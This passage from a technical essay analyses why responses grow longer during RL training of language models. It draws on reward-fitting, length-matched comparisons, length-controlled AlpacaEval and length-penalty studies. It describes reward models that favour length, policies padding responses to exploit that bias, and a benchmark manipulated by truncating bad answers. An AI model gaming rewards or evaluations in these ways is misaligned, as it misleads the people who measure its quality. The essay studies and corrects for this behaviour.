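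The same design could help separate the causes of length growth. Suppose two runs share a starting point, a loss and a length cap but have different rewards, and both lengthen responses by 1,000 tokens for shared reasons. If one run's reward adds another 200 tokens, subtracting one run's weights from the other's should remove most of the shared growth and leave a direction associated with the extra 200 tokens. The same subtraction would work for the paired GSPO and LUSPO runs, which differ in their loss. The method is only approximate because the causes may interact, and it requires checkpoints from both runs.

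### Testing a fitted reward directly

A direct test of the observer's mistake would start with a run whose responses grow even though its reward ignores length. Researchers would sample responses from the run's early checkpoints, fit a T-REX reward to the order of those checkpoints, and train a fresh copy of the starting model on that reward. They would then compare the trained model's accuracy and response length with those of the run's later checkpoints and of a model extrapolated from the same early checkpoints.

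If the new model's responses grew to the cap while its accuracy fell, the fitted reward would contain a spurious preference for length strong enough to do harm. If accuracy kept rising and length levelled off, the reward would have captured something more useful than length. Comparing the new model with the extrapolated one would show whether any excess length was already in the direction of training or appeared only when a policy optimised the reward. Repeating the test on a run with the same kind of reward but shrinking responses would show whether the inferred preference reversed.

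## What comparisons at equal length show

An observer who can't retrain a model on a fitted reward can still compare two checkpoints at equal response length to see what else changed. If the later checkpoint still does better, length can't explain the whole improvement. There are four main ways to hold length fixed.

| Method | What the observer compares | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Length bands | Responses of nearly the same length from both checkpoints | Both checkpoints write enough responses of that length |
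| Regression | All responses, after estimating and removing the effect of length | The formula for that effect is right |
| Equal-length segments | Excerpts with the same number of tokens | An unfinished excerpt can get a fair score |
| Intervention | Training runs that treat length differently | The intervention changes little besides length |

### Comparing responses of about 250 tokens

In the earlier T-REX example, mean length rose from 200 tokens to 300, with a standard deviation of 50, and accuracy rose from 40% to 50%. Suppose that longer responses are also more accurate within each checkpoint, by 4 percentage points per 100 tokens. Among responses of about 250 tokens, the early checkpoint is right 42% of the time and the late one 48%.

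The observer pairs these responses and labels the late one as better. Length no longer predicts the order, but correctness still does, weakly:

- In 27.8% of pairs (0.48 × 0.58), only the late response is right, which agrees with the label.
- In 21.8% of pairs (0.42 × 0.52), only the early response is right, which contradicts it.
- In the other half, both are right or both are wrong.

The best weight on a correct answer is $\log(27.8/21.8)$, or about 0.24, so the observer has evidence that something besides length improved. If both checkpoints had been right 45% of the time at this length, correctness would have matched the label as often as it contradicted it, and the best weight would have been zero.

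Matching does not show that length is worth nothing, because a constant reward per token cancels here, as it does in T-REX's equal segments.

Narrow bands also discard most of the data. Only about 10% of each checkpoint's responses have between 240 and 260 tokens. To have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference in accuracy at the usual 5% significance level, the observer needs about 1,100 responses in the band from each checkpoint, which means sampling about 11,000 from each. A band from 200 to 300 tokens would keep almost half the responses, but the late checkpoint's responses in that band would still be about 28 tokens longer on average.

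### Why both responses must answer the same prompt

Hard prompts tend to draw long answers, so responses of equal length from two checkpoints may come from different kinds of prompt. Suppose a model is right on 80% of easy prompts and 20% of hard ones, and training changes only the length of its responses, from 150 to 250 tokens on easy prompts and from 250 to 350 on hard ones. The 250-token responses then all come from hard prompts at the early checkpoint and from easy prompts at the late one. When these responses are compared, the late checkpoint appears to be 60 percentage points more accurate, although it hasn't improved. Comparing responses to the same prompt removes this error.

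Average response length can differ greatly between prompts. Nohara and colleagues measured the spread of lengths early in training as a fraction of the mean. For a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the spread was 0.45 among responses to the same prompt and 0.50 between the averages for different prompts, so roughly half the variation in length came from the prompts.

The same problem affects comparisons of correct and incorrect answers. Fatemi and colleagues describe brevity and accuracy as strongly correlated because correct answers were shorter on average across whole benchmarks. Those averages don't show that shortening an answer would make it more accurate, because incorrect answers probably come more often from hard problems.

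### How much of the reward gain in RLHF came from length

Before 2023, researchers had noticed that RLHF lengthened responses but had largely dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used length bands to measure how much it mattered. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO in three settings:

- WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to open questions.
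- Stack contains technical questions from StackExchange, with upvotes deciding which answer counts as better.
- RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both a good response and a deliberately worse one.

They sorted the responses from before and after PPO into bands of 20 tokens and calculated how much the reward model's average score rose within each band. They then averaged these gains, giving more weight to bands with more responses, and divided the result by the total gain.

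| Setting | Mean tokens before PPO | Mean tokens after PPO | Share of reward gain left at equal length | Share left with a stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27.2% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, nearly all the reward gain came from longer responses. On Stack, over half the gain remained when responses of equal length were compared, perhaps because responses there started close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

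The 2% figure is based on little data, because few WebGPT responses generated after ordinary PPO were as short as those generated before it. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept lengths closer together. Their length bands also combined responses to different prompts. The Bradley-Terry rule does not make scores comparable across prompts, so the exact shares are uncertain even where the lengths overlap.

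An observer who inferred a preference for length from the WebGPT run would have been right about the learner's reward, as in the invented run with a biased reward model.

### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{m}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $m$ is the response length and $L$ is a target, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward depends only on length and is highest at the target. A simpler comparison method kept the longest of eight responses sampled from the starting model. A panel of language-model judges compared each method's responses with those of the starting model.

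| Setting | PPO with the reward model | PPO with the length reward | Length reward, no KL penalty | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230 tokens) | 56% (118) | 53% (167) | 48% (141) |
| Stack | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 58% (248) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 51% (163) | 52% (117) |

The length reward did about as well as the learned reward model in all three settings. Length alone can't fully explain this, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight responses were longer than those from PPO with the length reward, yet the judges liked them less. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the model from padding its responses with repetitive text, so it had to reach the target length by writing more descriptively.

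In these runs the true reward depended only on length, yet the judges found the responses better. An observer who saw quality and length rise together could not conclude that the reward depended on quality.

### Attempts to stop the growth, and later results

Singhal and colleagues tried several changes to PPO, including stronger KL penalties, rescaled rewards, penalties on length, and leaving out long responses. Responses were usually shorter than under ordinary PPO but always longer than before training. The reward model's scores were always lower than under ordinary PPO. The length penalty failed to raise the reward at all in two of the three settings, and leaving out long responses also failed in two.

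They traced the problem mainly to the reward models. Always choosing the longer response would match only 56% to 63% of the preference labels, but among responses to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. The models had low confidence on most training pairs. Where their confidence was high, they mostly scored the longer response higher, even when the labels preferred the shorter one.

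Balancing the data, so that the preferred response was shorter as often as it was longer, had mixed effects. It removed most of the correlation on WebGPT, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. But on Stack, a policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before training, and judges preferred its responses to those from ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons.

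Later work has confirmed that length bias is hard to remove from reward models. Fein and colleagues found rank correlations between score and length of 0.37 and 0.27 for two recent reward models on the benchmark RewardBench 2. Their correction, fitted on other data, raised the first correlation to 0.44 and didn't significantly change the second. Some of this correlation may reflect real differences in quality.

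Other results are more encouraging than those of Singhal and colleagues. GR3, the multiplicative length discount, improved Qwen3-8B's chat scores while keeping its responses almost the same length as before training. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trained reward models with an added term that discourages reliance on spurious features. Policies trained with these reward models had higher win rates than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

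### Adjusting for length by regression

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed the regression behind the length-controlled win rates in the ExPO experiments. For each of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, the regression predicts the probability that the judge prefers the response of a model $m$ to that of a baseline $b$:

$$P(m \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

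The terms $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ measure the general quality of the two models. The next term depends on the difference between their response lengths, $\ell_m - \ell_b$, divided by its standard deviation $s$. The hyperbolic tangent flattens out, so going from slightly longer to much longer adds little. The last term accounts for instructions on which one model does unusually well.

To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions. Suppose the quality difference is 0.2, the length coefficient $\phi_m$ is 1, the last term is zero, and $m$ writes responses one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The predicted win rate is then $\sigma(0.2 + 0.76)$, or 72%. Without the length term, it is $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%.

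The adjustment made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues asked a GPT-4 model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

They also tried two coarse length bands, averaging separately over responses longer and shorter than the baseline's. This method was easier to exploit than the regression because a few good responses could decide the result for a whole band. Cutting a model's bad responses to a few characters raised its win rate by 40.8 points with the length bands, compared with 8.5 with the regression.

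An observer could use the early checkpoint as the baseline and the late one as $m$. A positive quality difference would mean that the judge is likely to prefer the late checkpoint's responses at equal length. Because the estimate compares responses to the same instruction, it avoids the problem with hard and easy prompts.

The regression still needs some overlap in length. If the late checkpoint always wrote more than the early one, no data would show how the judge would rate them at equal length, but the formula would return a number anyway. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for overlap. In one of its experiments, training lengthened responses by 1,883 characters on average, and the length-controlled win rate looked suspiciously high compared with the model's results on another benchmark. The paper suggests prompting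 such models for shorter or longer answers, which would create the missing overlap.

### Building equal-length pairs during training

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Comparison Unit in Sequence-Level Reinforcement Learning*, make the training algorithm itself compare text of equal length. Their method, EqLen, writes two responses to a prompt in parallel, token by token:

1. When one response ends, EqLen cuts the other at the same point, which gives two segments of equal length.
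2. The finished segment earns 1 if its answer is right and 0 otherwise. The unfinished segment earns the highest reward that any of its later continuations achieves.
3. If the two rewards differ, the pair enters the update. Otherwise EqLen skips it.
4. Two new continuations start from the unfinished response, and the process repeats. Updates for later pairs ignore the tokens that both continuations inherit.

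The two segments in each pair have the same length, so dividing the loss by length no longer changes their relative weight. With equal computing time, Qwen3-32B scored 84.2% on the 2025 AIME after training with EqLen, 78.8% with LUSPO, the next-best method, and 75.8% with GRPO.

Equal length probably accounts for only part of that gain. When Ding and colleagues stopped after the first pair for each question, the segments still had equal lengths, but accuracy was only 77.5%. The full method also obtained about six times as many usable training samples as GRPO from the same computing time.

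EqLen could even encourage longer responses. Suppose any finished answer has a 30% chance of being right, and an unfinished segment has five independent continuations. The unfinished segment then has an 83% chance of earning the reward, because only one continuation has to be right. The update would often favour the unfinished response over the finished one, even though both segments had the same length. The results tables give accuracy but not response length, so they do not show whether this happened.

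### When fixing length removes real improvement

Comparing responses at equal length leaves out any improvement a model achieves by writing more. In the 250-token example, accuracy rose by 10 points overall but by only 6 at equal length. The other 4 points came with the extra 100 tokens. If the model used those tokens to catch mistakes, those 4 points are a real improvement too.

Comparing responses of equal length can hide the entire gain in accuracy. In the earlier model, each attempt at a problem takes 500 tokens. If training raises the usual number of attempts from one to two, accuracy rises from about 30% to about 51%. But 1,000-token responses from either checkpoint contain two attempts and are right about 51% of the time. The observer therefore finds no improvement at equal length, even though the reward was for correctness alone.

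A serious objection to treating the equal-length result as the "true" improvement is that length is sometimes part of doing the task well. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare models as if their responses had the same length, an assumption that may not suit every instruction. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* notes that users sometimes explicitly ask for longer, more detailed answers.

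The 6 points can also mislead, even when the prompts match. A 250-token response is unusually long for the early checkpoint and unusually short for the late one. The early checkpoint might write that much mainly when it runs into trouble, and the late one might write so little mainly when the solution goes smoothly. The comparison would then overstate the improvement. To find out how much of the length a model needs, researchers have to change the length themselves.

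### Penalising length during training

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that when the reward depends only on correctness, a right answer earns the same reward whether it takes 50 tokens or 2,000. Adding a length penalty trains the model to drop tokens it doesn't need, and comparing its accuracy with that of an unpenalised run shows how many tokens it can drop without losing accuracy.

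Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *Shorten After You're Right* that when they penalised length from the start of training on logic puzzles, responses quickly collapsed to very short outputs and accuracy became unstable or fell. Their method, Short-RL, penalises only correct responses that exceed the shortest correct one by more than a set margin (200 tokens for the logic puzzles), and only while accuracy is close to its best level so far.

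They compared it with a method called Efficient, which reduces the reward for a correct response based on its length relative to other correct ones. The table gives average accuracy at the end of training and average response length in tokens.

| Training setup | No length penalty | Short-RL | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-RL (puzzles) | 79% (2,632) | 93% (535) | 68% (843) |
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 47.2% (3,072) | 48.0% (1,700) | 35.5% (1,537) |
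| Open-Reasoner-Zero (mathematics) | 43.0% (840) | 42.9% (670) | 37.8% (655) |
| SimpleRL-Reason (mathematics) | 42.2% (791) | 43.9% (620) | 32.2% (532) |

On the logic puzzles, about four fifths of the unpenalised model's tokens were unnecessary for the accuracy it reached. In the mathematics runs, the share was between a fifth and almost half. In the Open-Reasoner-Zero results, Short-RL and Efficient produced responses of nearly the same length, but their accuracy differed by five points, so how training shortened the responses mattered more than their final length.

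Several other experiments found that models could write much less without losing accuracy:

- In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), a length penalty cut responses on a yes-or-no task about stories from 114.5 tokens to 16.7, while accuracy rose from 88.7% to 91.9%. The paper expects penalties to be harder to balance in long-form writing.
- *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) reports reasoning that was 47.3% shorter, with accuracy 1.48% higher. Cutting length too aggressively lowered accuracy, and training on easy problems made the reasoning collapse quickly.
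- *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) reduced length by more than half at similar accuracy, with a penalty that weakens when accuracy suffers.

Penalties don't always work this well. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) finds that simply adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often makes performance worse, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem. *DLER* (2025) instead attributes the drop in performance under one simple penalty, which cuts off long responses, to poor optimisation. Its training on a small dataset shortened responses by 55% but lowered accuracy on some tasks. Merging some of the weight changes back into the original model restored the accuracy and still left responses 47% shorter.

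An intervention meant to shorten responses can also lengthen them. Nohara and colleagues tried GFPO, which samples 16 responses and trains only on the 8 shortest, and responses grew longer than without it. The researchers suspect that GFPO removed long wrong answers from the training data, so the model never learned to avoid them.

A model may need long responses to discover a method that it can later carry out in fewer tokens, so a successful length penalty doesn't prove that the earlier growth was useless. This would explain why Yuan and colleagues' early penalty did so much harm, while a penalty in a second stage of training shortened the logic responses from 2,632 tokens to 763 and raised accuracy from 79% to 82%. A penalty can also change how the model works. For example, a model that checked a text word by word might start judging whole paragraphs, which saves tokens but misses errors.

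### What a small penalty reveals about a preference for length

If a small penalty is enough to make responses shorter, the reward for each extra token must have been small too. The formula for length growth under a KL penalty makes this precise. With a penalty of $p$ per token, the change in mean length becomes

$$\Delta = \frac{(\beta - p)\,\sigma^2 + \operatorname{Cov}(Q,L)}{\lambda}$$

where $\beta$ is the direct reward per token and the covariance measures how far better responses tend to be longer. Length falls only if $p$ is greater than $\beta + \operatorname{Cov}(Q,L)/\sigma^2$. As long as better responses aren't shorter on average, a fall in length means that the direct reward per token is less than the penalty.

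If a correct answer earns 1 point and a penalty of 0.0001 points per token shortens responses, then ten thousand extra tokens must be worth less than one correct answer. In the earlier example, the T-REX fit to unmatched responses made a correct answer worth only about ten tokens, so it would have overstated the value of length at least a thousandfold.

The observer could also search for the per-token penalty that keeps response length constant. In the earlier hypothetical run with a reward of 0.002 per token, that penalty is 0.002. In the run where length rose only because better responses were longer, it is 0.001, even though length itself earned no reward. This penalty therefore measures the total incentive to write more, without separating a preference for length from the usefulness of longer responses.

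These calculations assume that the penalty affects training in proportion to its size in the reward, which may not be true of real algorithms. Yuan and colleagues set Efficient's coefficient to 0.02 for Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Reason, so a correct response could lose at most 2% of its reward for being long. Accuracy still fell by about 5 and 10 points, respectively. A policy that maximised the reward would not give up so many correct answers to avoid such a small penalty, so something in the training must have amplified the penalty or otherwise disrupted learning.

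GRPO's division by the spread of rewards can amplify a penalty, as it could GR3's tiny discount. When every response in a group is correct, only the penalties differ, so they count as much as the difference between right and wrong answers does in other groups. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) used GRPO and found that a penalty with a weight of 0.1 shortened responses further while preserving accuracy. That suggests the extra tokens were dispensable, but because the division rescales the penalty, its weight doesn't show how strong a penalty was needed to remove them.

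RLOO, one of the algorithms in Nohara and colleagues' comparison, would be better suited to measuring the size of a length penalty relative to the reward for a correct answer. It subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the prompt but doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards, so a penalty of a thousandth of a point stays a thousandth of the reward for a correct answer.
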